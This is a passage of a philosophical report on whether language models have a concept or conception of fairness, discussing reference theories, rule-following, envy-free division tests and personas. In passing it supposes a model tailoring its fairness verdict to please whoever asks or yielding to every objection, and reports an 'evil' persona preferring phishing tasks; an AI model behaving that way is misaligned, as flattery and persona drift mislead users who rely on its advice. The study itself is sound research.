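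Kim and colleagues sorted the definitions into three kinds. Some based equity on need, such as by giving food donations to the recipients who need them most. Others based it on contribution, such as by rewarding people in proportion to the quality or quantity of their work or the time they spent on it. The rest equated equity with equality, such as by requiring "equal statistics across groups". These kinds closely match three of the conceptions that lead to different divisions of the freelancers' $9,000.

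Leaving a term undefined is harmless when everyone in a field would define it the same way, which is why chemists seldom define "water" in their papers. But a reader who finds "equity" in one of the 148 papers without a definition, and looks for one in the rest of the field, will find at least three. The review is only indirect evidence about "fair", since it included only papers with a form of "equity" or "inequity" in the title, abstract or keywords. Still, the most frequent keywords in the fairness papers were "fairness" and "algorithmic fairness", so these researchers often treat the two topics together.

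### What each account implies for "fair"

On Koch's account, the chain must start from something, but nobody ever introduced "fair" by pointing at fairness. Millière and Buckner's survey of the debate, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), reports an argument that some meaningful words, including "justice", have no clear referent in the world. The chain for "fair" might start from standard cases, such as cheating at a game or cutting a cake. But if a model applies the word as its training texts do, it preserves their disagreement. Some of those texts call pay by results fair and others call equal pay fair, and continuity with both does not favor either use.

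Green accepts that "Aristotle" will be ambiguous in a model's output if the training text contains many mentions of both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis the shipping magnate. The context will often show which man a sentence is about, but sometimes there will be no fact of the matter. If "fair" worked the same way, it would be ambiguous between fair-by-work and fair-by-heads. But the freelancers keep arguing after they have separated their two standards, whereas nobody who knows about both men argues over which of them is really Aristotle.

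Another of Green's examples fits "fair" better. "The metal is not warm enough" has no definite content until we know whether the speaker wants to keep a plate of food warm or work iron. Green suggests that a model's readers can often supply the purpose. But the freelancers would supply different standards, so their model's answer would still have no single meaning for both of them.

On Evans's account, the producers of "Aristotle" were the people who met him. The producers of "fair" are harder to identify. The closest equivalents are people who judge real disputes, such as arbitrators, but a prompt can give a model much of the information they use, such as the freelancers' hours, bills and agreement. The boundary between people who maintain the practice and models that only borrow from it is therefore less clear for "fair" than for names. Grindrod allows that a consumer with enough influence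 can change a practice, and a model that advises a great many people might eventually change what they call fair.

To apply Millikan's theory, we would ask why people keep using "fair". Plausibly, they do so because calling a division unfair pressures others to justify or change it. The word can do this whichever conception of fairness the speaker holds, so a model could inherit the function without inheriting a conception. But on Millikan's theory, a statement's truth depends on whether it maps onto a state of affairs, and speakers with rival conceptions map "fair" onto different divisions. Her theory would settle which division makes the model's statement true only if the word had separate lines of descent, perhaps one through wage bargaining and another through family life.

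Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that "$6,000 to $3,000 would be fair" means nothing until somebody reads it. But when people call something fair, their intentions may not settle which conception of fairness they mean either. In Dworkin's example, a father tells his children not to be unfair, and he intends them to follow the concept of fairness rather than his own conception of it. If a definite meaning required intending a particular conception, his instruction would have no definite meaning.

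### Four possible results

Suppose a model tells the freelancers that a $6,000 to $3,000 split would be fair. The accounts above leave four main possibilities for what it has inherited.

| What the model inherits | What its answer means | Can the second freelancer disagree with it? |
|---|---|---|
| The shared concept and no conception | The split is right by whatever standard of fairness is correct | Yes |
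| A dominant usage, such as shares by work | The split matches the work done | Only about who did how much work |
| Several meanings | The split meets the standard that fits the context | Only about whether the split meets that standard |
| Nothing determinate | Nothing settles a single meaning | Only after choosing an interpretation |

The most common use of "fair" might determine what a model means by it, since common usage can change a word's meaning. Green gives the example of "beg the question", which once meant only to assume what is in dispute. So many people used it to mean "raise the question" that it now means that too. But the phrase also kept its old meaning, so even a very common use need not replace the others. Counting uses of "fair" probably wouldn't show which conception is dominant, because many everyday uses only condemn cheating or favouritism and so don't support any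 one conception. Which uses to count is also unclear, because the people who rate a model's answers in later training may not use the word as the people who wrote the original text did.

If the model inherited several meanings of "fair", we would expect it to switch between them. But different splits for siblings and contractors wouldn't prove that it switches, since both splits may fit a single conception of fairness.

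A model might fail to inherit a determinate meaning of "fair" in a strong or a mild sense. In the strong sense, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend, nothing the model writes about fairness is true or false. In the mild sense, the word has several candidate meanings and no fact determines which one it has, which philosophers call indeterminacy. One standard treatment of indeterminate words counts a sentence as true if it is true on every candidate meaning. "It would be unfair for her to keep all $9,000" would then be true, while "$6,000 to $3,000 would be fair" would be neither true nor false. A model could therefore make definite statements about standard cases, but not about cases where the conceptions of fairness disagree.

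### Dworkin's shared concept and Moral Twin Earth

A model can inherit a shared concept of fairness only if there is one. Dworkin thought there is, because people who disagree about hard cases can still use the same standard cases as benchmarks. Burge's later paper "Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind" (1986) gives this view some support. He imagined someone who comes to suspect that sofas are works of art or religious objects rather than furniture for sitting on. A dictionary won't persuade this person, but they are still talking about sofas, because they and their critics can argue about the same examples. So two people can share a concept even if neither defers to the other about its definition.

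Text contains many standard cases of unfairness, so a model could plausibly inherit those. But something must also determine what "fair" applies to in the remaining cases. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it, much as H2O regulates our use of "water".

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged this answer in a series of papers from the early 1990s. They adapted Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ. "Water" refers to XYZ there. If travellers from the two planets compared the chemistry of their liquids, they would realise they had been talking about different things and had nothing left to dispute.

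Horgan and Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" as we do, to judge conduct and decide how to act. Suppose that our use tracks the consequences of actions while theirs tracks duties, perhaps because they are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy than we are. On Boyd's account, the two peoples mean different things by "right", so they have no moral disagreement. Horgan and Timmons found this hard to believe, because the two peoples seem to disagree about what is right, and learning what regulates their words wouldn't end the argument.

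The same thought experiment can be run with "fair". Suppose contribution regulates our use of the word and headcount regulates people's use of it on the other planet. If we call a split of $6,000 and $3,000 fair and a visitor from there insists on $4,500 each, we seem to disagree about how to divide the money. The causal account would also imply that two language models meant different things by "fair" if developers trained one on texts by people who reward work and the other on texts by people who share equally. Asking which model's recommendation was really fair would then be as pointless as asking which planet's liquid was really water, yet someone with $9,000 to divide would still need to know which recommendation to follow.

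Moral Twin Earth therefore counts against the idea that a model's "fair" means whatever standard dominated its training text. It supports Dworkin's claim that people with different standards can share a concept, but it also makes inheritance a less convincing explanation of how they share it. The two planets have no common history, so neither people could have got the word from the other. Their words are alike in how people use them to guide action. If this is what matters, a history of human use won't be enough to give a model the concept, and whether the model has it will depend on how the model itself uses the word.

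J. L. Dowell objected to the thought experiment in 2016, arguing that our intuitions about an imaginary language are poor evidence of what its words mean, because speaking English well doesn't make us competent in the language of Twin Earth. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word, since they may be disputing how it should be used. If so, a sense of real disagreement doesn't prove a shared meaning. These replies weaken the argument against causal accounts, but they don't give the freelancers a reason to treat the majority usage in a model's training text as the answer to their dispute.

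### Learning the dispute instead of a verdict

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that models learn the social structure of moral discourse rather than one set of verdicts. On their theory, values exist through the history of people using and contesting them, and the concept of fairness consists of its relations to other ideas. A child learns that effort earns reward and that some behaviour breaks the rules, and comes to associate these ideas with the word "fair". When the child shouts "That's unfair!", the child draws on all of these ideas, including any the child has misunderstood. Other people then learn in part from the child's use of the word.

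A society has many such sets of ideas, and they contradict one another. Because text records so many of them, Pock and colleagues conclude that a base model already grasps fairness "in concept", disagreements included. They distinguish pluralism in content, which gives a model many values but assigns each a fixed meaning, from pluralism in concept, which preserves the diversity of meanings within each value. They think that training on human ratings tends to replace this diversity with the views of whoever trained the model. In their view, methods that have a model improve its own answers using written principles come closer to pluralism in concept, because they draw on what the model has already learned.

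Pock and colleagues' account fits the mixed sources of a model's training text, and it is compatible with the finding by Yu and colleagues that base models already contain detectable moral categories. But Pock and colleagues offer no experiment, and their conclusion depends largely on how they define a concept. If a concept is just a set of relations, any system that records those relations has the concept. A good library records all sides of the dispute over fairness, but nobody would say that a library means something by "fair". Unlike a library, a model also produces answers, but to recommend one figure to the freelancers, it must give some considerations priority. Pock and colleagues say that models fail to prioritise contexts as people do, and they count this as an advantage for representing a whole society.

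They also acknowledge that text leaves out many people, such as communities with strong oral traditions, but they maintain that language is the best guide to values, partly because people have done terrible things in the name of unobjectionable values. This argument is weak for fairness, because people also show what they consider fair by how they split money and which offers they refuse, and the rules they follow may never appear in writing.

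A base model could largely meet Gallie's condition that each party know that others contest its use of the concept, by learning the rival accounts of fairness and which people tend to give them. But the argument by Pock and colleagues doesn't show that a base model has a use of its own to maintain.

A tester could check Pock and colleagues' claim about later training by comparing a base model with a version of it trained to give advice. Because base models only continue text, she would give both models a story about the $9,000 job that breaks off just before an arbitrator names the woman's fair share, and collect several hundred endings from each. If the claim is right, the base model's figures should cluster around several of the four answers ($3,500, $4,500, $6,000 and $7,200), and the trained model's around fewer. The tester should also vary the narrator, since a base model that writes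 $6,000 in a business memo and $4,500 in a letter to a friend may only be imitating different authors. Clusters that appeared with every narrator would be better evidence than a single broad peak near $5,000 that the base model keeps the rival conceptions separate.

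## Whether a model's own use settles on one concept

A model that didn't inherit a particular conception of fairness might still have one because of its own use of the word "fair". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes two ideas that run through most theories of mental content, information and use. On the first, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, as some neurons represent edges because they fire when there are edges. On the second, what a state represents depends on the reasoning and behaviour it leads to. Fair divisions share no visible feature, so use is the more promising basis for "fair". But Chalmers warns that use theories, though better suited to abstract concepts, often leave it indeterminate which concept someone has.

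### The inferences around "fair"

On conceptual role accounts, a word gets its meaning from the inferences it is used in. The philosopher Robert Brandom distinguished three versions of this view, and *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) applies them to language models. Weak inferentialism holds only that a word needs inferential connections to have a meaning. Strong inferentialism holds that these connections are enough, provided they include the situations that call for the word and the actions that follow from it. Hyper-inferentialism holds that inferences between sentences are enough by themselves. On the strong version, a text-only model is at a disadvantage with "red" because it never sees anything red. It is better placed with "fair", since a prompt can describe most of what matters. It is weaker on the actions that follow from calling something fair, because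 a model that only gives advice doesn't carry them out, for example by handing over money.

Some inferences end in a judgment about fairness, such as the one from "she did two thirds of the work" to "$6,000 is fair". Others start from such a judgment, such as the one from "the split is unfair to him" to "she owes him a reason or a better offer". The two freelancers agree about what follows from unfairness but disagree about what makes a split unfair. This would explain how they can share a concept of fairness and have different conceptions of it. To have the concept, a model would need to make the inferences they share, and to have a conception, it would need settled grounds of its own for judging a split fair or unfair.

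To find out which grounds a model uses, a tester has to make them conflict, because a model can list everyone's grounds. Suppose the model accepts that a woman's $6,000 share is fair because she did two thirds of the work, and the tester then adds that her partner has to pay for his child's operation. Someone who judges by desert alone would still call $6,000 fair, though they might urge her to be generous. Someone who also gives weight to need might stop calling it fair. The tester should then present the same facts in the opposite order. If the model's verdict follows whichever consideration came last, it has no settled grounds.

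These accounts have a well-known difficulty. If every inference contributes to the meaning of "fair", then the freelancers mean different things by it, and so do almost any two people. If only the shared inferences contribute, then conceptual role determines the general concept of fairness but not a particular conception of it.

### Making the best sense of a speaker

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined using all the physical facts about a man called Karl to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Donald Davidson, who had named this project "radical interpretation" the year before, let the interpreter use only behaviour. Chalmers points out that Lewis's version was never practical for people, because nobody has complete information about Karl's brain. Developers, however, have nearly complete information about a model's calculations.

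The interpreter has to work out the model's beliefs, desires and meanings together, because the same behaviour can fit several combinations. A model that recommends giving her $6,000 and her partner $3,000 might use "fair" to mean shares in proportion to work, and believe that she did two thirds of it. If she typed the question, the model might instead use "fair" to mean equal shares, but aim to please whoever is asking. Having her partner ask the question would help to separate these interpretations.

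Davidson also told interpreters to be charitable, that is, to assume that most of a speaker's beliefs are true. Accuracy is also one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for beliefs in language models, according to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*. Charity works well for the standard cases of unfairness, where every interpreter agrees on the truth. In the cases that divide people, an egalitarian interpreter and one who thinks fairness means people getting what they deserve would count different answers as true, so they might interpret the same model differently.

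Prediction is a more neutral guide. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) describes a version of this view on which an interpreter should attribute the coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires that best predicts behaviour. Suppose desert predicts 70 of a model's verdicts on 100 cases that separate the candidate concepts, and desert with an exception for friends predicts 85. A list of the verdicts matches all 100 but can't predict the next one. The interpreter should test the first two on new cases, and accept the exception only if it still improves prediction enough to justify the added complexity.

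### Rabbits and sums

W. V. Quine argued that even perfect evidence of this kind leaves meaning unsettled. In his example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because all three are present whenever one of them is. The linguist can't settle the question by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because "same" also has to be translated, and it can be translated to suit any of the three. Quine concluded that no fact makes any one of these translations the correct one.

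*Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) shows that learners can learn words despite infinitely many candidate meanings if they rank the candidates by plausibility, even weakly. A model's training may similarly favour some candidates over others. Such a ranking explains how learners settle on a meaning, but it doesn't answer Quine, who denied that there was a single correct meaning to settle on.

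Quine's alternatives wouldn't trouble the freelancers, because they never change who gets what. The alternatives in Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein do. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, so your past sums don't establish that 125 is the right answer, given what you meant. Reciting a rule for addition doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule too. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) traces this point to Wittgenstein's remark that any course of action can agree with a rule under some interpretation.

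Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the argument to language models. A model's training text is a finite history of use, and so is any benchmark. They conclude that a good score doesn't establish that a model has acquired the rule the benchmark is meant to test, even if the benchmark includes some unfamiliar cases.

### Envy-freeness with a cut-off

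The same problem arises for fairness. Compare envy-freeness with a mixed rule that requires a division to be envy-free if there are no more goods than people, and to maximize total welfare otherwise. Suppose that nothing may go to waste.

Ana and Ben have a lamp and a chair to divide. Ana values the lamp at 20 and the chair at 10, while Ben values them at 50 and 60. A model gives Ana the lamp and Ben the chair, so neither envies the other. Giving Ben both would have raised the total from 80 to 110, so the model isn't simply maximising welfare. But even a thousand cases with two people and two goods could not show whether the model uses envy-freeness or the mixed rule.

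A case with one lamp and three identical chairs can do this. Ana now values the lamp at 40 and each chair at 20, and Ben values the lamp at 10 and each chair at 30.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and one chair | Two chairs | 60 | 60 | 120 | Envy-freeness |
| Lamp | Three chairs | 40 | 90 | 130 | Mixed rule |

The first row is the only envy-free division. In the second row, Ana values Ben's chairs at 60 and her lamp at 40, so she envies him.

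If the model picks the first row, a sceptic can move the cut-off to five goods, and then to six, but a tester can reasonably ignore this because nobody has given a reason for such a cut-off. If the model picks the second row, the mixed rule must be taken seriously, and some 2024 models did move from favouring low envy to favouring high totals as the number of goods grew.

One reply to Kripke appeals to dispositions, meaning what someone would do in cases that haven't come up. The reply looks stronger for a model than for a person. If its weights and settings are fixed, a model has a definite probability of giving each possible answer to every prompt it can accept, so there is a fact about what it would do with four goods, or forty. But dispositions include mistakes. A child who forgets to carry when adding long numbers is disposed to give wrong sums, but still means plus by "plus". In the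 same way, a disposition to give Ben three chairs could come from following the mixed rule or from trying to avoid envy and failing.

### A rule or a failed attempt

One check is to make the task easy enough to rule out inability, as with the equal division for Ana, Ben and Cleo. If the model then chooses the envy-free division, its earlier answers were probably failed attempts to find one.

A sharp change in a model's answers as the number of goods grows is weaker evidence than it seems that the model is following a rule with a cut-off, because a failing attempt to follow a different rule doesn't always get worse gradually. In the addition experiments by Barman and colleagues, models with nearly perfect scores on sums of familiar length collapsed on longer ones. Modifications from earlier research let the models add longer numbers before this happened, but didn't prevent it. Barman and colleagues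 take such collapses as a sign that the models hadn't acquired the rule for addition. They also cite research showing that success with longer numbers depends heavily on how a model represents the positions of digits, so part of the problem may be in carrying out the rule. Either way, nobody supposes that these models mean something like quus by "plus" merely because they fail abruptly.

Barman and colleagues also test separately whether a model can write a general procedure and whether it can apply it, which a single answer doesn't distinguish. They took 214 school maths problems, each paired with a variant that has the same structure but a different story and numbers, and asked models to write a general function for the problem and then apply it to the variant. A tester could similarly ask a model to write a procedure for dividing any number of goods fairly among any number of people. A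 procedure that always avoids envy would support the view that the model's high-total divisions were mistakes, while one with a clause for larger numbers of goods would support the mixed rule. The model might only be reciting a definition, though, so the tester should also show it a case where its procedure and its earlier verdict disagree, and ask which one to correct.

The model's response to criticism is probably the best evidence of which rule it follows. The tester points out that Ana envies Ben. If the model treats this as an error and changes the division, but rejects false complaints, its rule was to avoid envy. The false complaints are needed because a model that gives way to every objection would change its answer whatever rule it followed. The model may instead reply that a little envy matters less when there are many goods to enjoy. If it also applies the same cut-off in new cases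 and objects when other people ignore it, this mixed rule is a conception of fairness, though an unusual one. Some models might do neither consistently, in which case there may be no fact about which rule they were following.

Kripke's own solution is that you count as meaning plus because other people would correct you if you answered 5. Barman and colleagues object that a model taking a test faces only a fixed record of past judgments, whereas people hold a speaker to a rule continually. But users correct models in conversation, and developers correct them in training. The bigger problem for fairness is that these corrections conflict. Nearly everyone would object to a rule that depended only on the number of goods, so a community could make the mixed rule count as a mistake. However, half of that community might correct a model for dividing by work, and the other half for dividing equally.

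*Machines of Meaning* (2024) treats rules as models of the consistencies we observe in behaviour, not as what produces it. If that is right, envy-freeness and the mixed rule are two descriptions of what the model does, and the tester should use the better description. This view fits the idea of an operative conception well, but it makes it hard to say that the model got something wrong by its own standard.

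### The ambiguity barrier

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that word statistics can't determine what any word means. He treats a language as a one-to-one matching between concepts and words. Someone who knows the language has the concepts, the words, the matching, and a sense of how likely each word is in each context. A language model learns only the likelihoods. He then imagines two communities, such as humans and intelligent ants, whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts. He argues that both could still have the same number of concepts, use the same words for them, and have the same likelihoods. A model trained on the humans' text would then be identical to one trained on the ants' text, and nothing in it would show which community's concepts its words stood for. Nissani concludes that the words have no meaning for the model.

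The weakest step in Nissani's argument is the claim that the likelihoods could match. He relies on the principle that whatever exists is possible, but the existence of one language shows only that this language is possible. In human text, "half" fits into countless calculations. An ant word with the same statistics would fit into all the same calculations, so on a conceptual role account it would mean half. Nissani could answer that the ants' number words also stand for something else. But then the two sets of concepts would have exactly the same structure. He assumes that structure isn't enough for meaning, which conceptual role theorists and their critics disagree about.

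He also assumes that whatever gives a word its meaning must be something the model could use to work out that meaning. Someone who thinks meaning comes partly from deference or causal history would deny this. The model's text did come from humans, even if nothing inside the model could prove it.

Nissani contrasts models with human brains, where single cells respond to particular people or ideas, and says current models have no such set of concepts. But researchers have found internal features in models that respond to specific people and topics. This finding weakens the contrast, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity, since a model trained on the ants' text would have the same features.

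Even if the argument worked, it would not be specific to fairness, because Nissani's barrier would make "fair" no more uncertain than "lamp". He also assumes that everyone in a community matches the same word to the same concept, so nobody there could dispute the meaning of "fair". A tester wants to know whether a model uses "fair" to mean equality or desert, a question that doesn't arise for its use of "lamp".

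### What has the concept

It may be a mistake to ask whether "the model" has a conception of fairness, as this report has done so far, because one set of weights takes part in many conversations and can speak as many different characters. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the character in a conversation has a mind if we can't predict the conversation without attributing mental states to the character, and that the underlying network only simulates the character. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of one conversation. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to this entity, which lets us discuss what it thinks is fair without first settling whether it has a mind.

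Beckmann and Butlin consider three candidates the strongest. The first is the network as it runs in a single conversation. The second is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, where a persona is a stable character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. The third is the set of mechanisms behind a persona, wherever it appears. Later training gives most models a default persona, the helpful assistant, but a conversation can draw them away from it.

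Gilg and colleagues report evidence that some of a model's evaluations depend on its persona. They found a direction in the model's activations that tracked which tasks it preferred. In the default assistant, activations in that direction were high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. In an "evil" persona, they were high for phishing. A direction for fairness might likewise track what the current persona considers fair, in which case the network would have no view of fairness apart from the persona's.

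Suppose that a model's assistant persona divides goods according to contribution, that another of its personas divides them equally, and that the model shifts from the assistant persona to the other one during a long conversation. How we should describe the conception of fairness here depends on what we think holds it, such as the model or one of its personas.

| What has the concept | What it has |
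|---|---|
| The network | No single conception, because it switches |
| A persona, across all conversations | Desert for the assistant, equality for the other |
| The network in this one conversation | Desert at first, then a change to equality |
| A persona, within this one conversation | Two conceptions, belonging to two successive characters |

A model that plays a role does not always adopt a new conception of fairness. If it is asked to speak as a trade unionist, it may recommend equal shares only because a trade unionist would. Beckmann and Butlin cite research by Sturgeon and colleagues in which playing a historical figure left a model's internal representations of truth largely unchanged, while a change of persona altered them more deeply. A tester could similarly check whether a model's internal representations of a fair split change along with its recommendation.

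A conversation can also keep a model in one character. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that had led a model to call itself a "ghost in the machine" and altered the stored activations for its earlier replies without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model described itself as a ghost every time, while the altered model called itself a language model every time. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a model's earlier verdicts on fairness could influence its later ones through stored activations as well as through the text.

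The choice of bearer affects how a tester should combine results. Suppose a model recommends $6,000 throughout 50 conversations and $4,500 throughout another 50. Pooled, the answers look inconsistent, even though each conversation was consistent. One of the models in the pirate experiments varied more between runs than within them. A user who needs advice about one job may care only about the conversation. A developer who wants all customers to get the same advice should care about the assistant persona, and also about the network if people can easily bring out other characters.

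### People shift too

Most people switch between criteria of fairness or blend them. In the grapefruit experiments, people divided the fruit differently depending on whether the same numbers described needs or pleasures. Konow (2003), in *Which Is the Fairest One of All?*, reviewed a wide range of surveys and experiments and concluded that no single theory of justice fits them. He argues that people weigh three principles according to context: meeting basic needs, making the total benefit large, and rewarding people in proportion to what they are responsible for. We still say that people have a concept of fairness, so it would be unreasonable to deny one to a model just because its verdicts vary or mix several criteria.

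Yaari and Bar-Hillel also allow a good enough theory to overrule some of people's judgments, since they seek a reflective equilibrium between the two. An interpreter could likewise count a few stray verdicts from a model as errors.

The comparison between human and model shifts has limits. The human shifts mostly follow differences that people can defend as relevant, such as the difference between needing vitamins and liking the taste of grapefruit. Some of the models' shifts followed the order in which a prompt listed the recipients, which nobody could defend as relevant. People also respond to irrelevant wording, so this is a difference of degree. Measuring it would require giving people and models the same irrelevant changes.

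Self-interest explains another part of the variation among people. Konow reports that people in bargaining experiments tend to describe decisions that favoured them as fair, and that views of fairness usually converge once people have nothing to gain. A model advising the freelancers gets none of the $9,000, so its judgments have one less reason to vary.

The surveys may also be weaker evidence about individuals than they seem. When Konow's own questionnaires included contrasting versions of a story, each person saw at most one of them. A difference in answers between versions is therefore a difference between groups, and each person might have been consistent if asked about both. Repeated runs of a model are somewhat like such a survey if each conversation is a separate bearer of the concept. But people in a survey differ in upbringing and experience, while runs of the same prompt differ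 only by chance.

Konow's theory also shows how easily a generous interpretation can become empty. If context sets the weights, and the interpreter chooses them after seeing the verdict, the theory fits every possible record, just as quus-like rules fit every finite list of sums. To credit a person or a model with a weighted conception, we need to say before seeing the verdicts which contexts favour need and which favour contribution. Konow supports his theory by looking for the same pattern across many studies, and a tester would have to find a similar pattern in one model's verdicts.

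### Taking part in the dispute

People also argue about fairness with others who disagree, which a table of verdicts can't show. To do the same, a model would have to recognise the rival views, give reasons for its own and revise it when others give good reasons to.

It would also have to be in a real disagreement. In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), Chalmers proposed testing for this by barring both sides from using the disputed word and seeing whether they can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they can't, the dispute was only about the word. The freelancers' argument passes this test, because they still disagree about what they owe each other. Chalmers allows that the test may not work for the most basic concepts, such as the moral "ought", because there may be no simpler words to restate the disagreement in.

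To run the test on a model, the tester bans the words "fair", "just", "equitable" and "deserve", then asks whether the second freelancer would wrong his partner by insisting on $4,500. If the model earlier called $6,000 the only fair share and now answers that he would wrong his partner, its disagreement with him is about more than a word. It might instead answer that work supports one figure and equal standing supports the other, and that the choice is up to the partners. That could be sensible advice, but it would contain no position for him to dispute.

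Plunkett and Sundell describe a kind of dispute over how to use a word that can still be worth having. Two people can agree on every detail of an interrogation method and still argue about whether it is torture. The argument matters because people treat whatever they call torture as legally and morally forbidden. On this view, the freelancers might each be arguing for a definition of "fair" because the word strongly influences who gets paid. A model could join such an argument even if it meant something different by "fair" than either of them does. It would need to favour one use of the word and give reasons that bear on the word's purpose, for example that paying by the hour encourages people to work slowly.

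Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that models respond to the norms of conversation, since they adjust when other people challenge what they produce. But they don't own those norms, because they don't treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable. This distinction is useful here, even if it is less sharp than Leighton suggests. Within one conversation, a user can quote a model's earlier verdict back to it and ask it to be consistent. In a new conversation without access to the old one, the model has no record of what it said and its weights are unchanged, so any revision the user obtained applied only to the earlier conversation.

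Most existing tests weren't designed to detect any of this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, but only 33 asked for justifications and only 28 checked consistency. Snoswell and colleagues recommend judging the quality of a model's reasoning and its steerability, meaning how well it can adopt different ethical frameworks on request. Steerability is good evidence that a model recognises the rival conceptions of fairness. But too much of it suggests that the model isn't taking part in the dispute between them, because a participant defends a view rather than adopting whichever one was last requested.

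A tester could measure revision by raising two objections, equal in length and confidence, with a model that favours shares by work. One is that the hours were unequal only because the client kept phoning her and never him, and the other is that equal shares are easier to calculate. The model should at least reconsider its verdict after the first objection, but it should ignore the second. If it changes its verdict, it should also give the new verdict in a similar case later in the conversation, such as two builders whose client dealt with only one of them.

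### Three standards

We can more easily answer whether a model has a concept of fairness if we choose one of three standards, each harder to meet than the one before.

The shared concept of fairness has the least demanding requirements. The model has to judge standard cases, including unfamiliar ones, as most people do, and draw the usual conclusions, such as that someone who has received an unfair share has grounds for complaint. Ordinary users should be able to predict its verdicts in simple cases. It doesn't have to take a side on whether the freelancers should divide the money by work or equally, and if it does, it doesn't have to do so consistently.

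The next standard requires the model to use one conception of fairness within a given context. The tester fixes the setting, language and character, and writes down a conception before seeing the results. That conception must predict the model's verdicts clearly better than its rivals do on new cases where they disagree, allowing for mistakes that disappear when the task is made easier. The model should also use the conception as a reason, defending verdicts that follow it and correcting ones that don't. A blended conception can qualify if its weights are predictable. Under this standard, we can say that a model uses desert when it advises contractors without making any claim about how it advises siblings.

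The most demanding standard requires a stable conception across contexts. The same conception must predict the model's verdicts when the tester changes the order of the names, the wording, the language, the model's role and, if the claim is about the network, its persona. The verdicts may still vary, but only with facts that the conception treats as relevant. Only good arguments should change the conception itself. Many people who argue confidently about fairness would fail this standard, so a model that fails it may still have the shared concept, or a conception that holds in some contexts.
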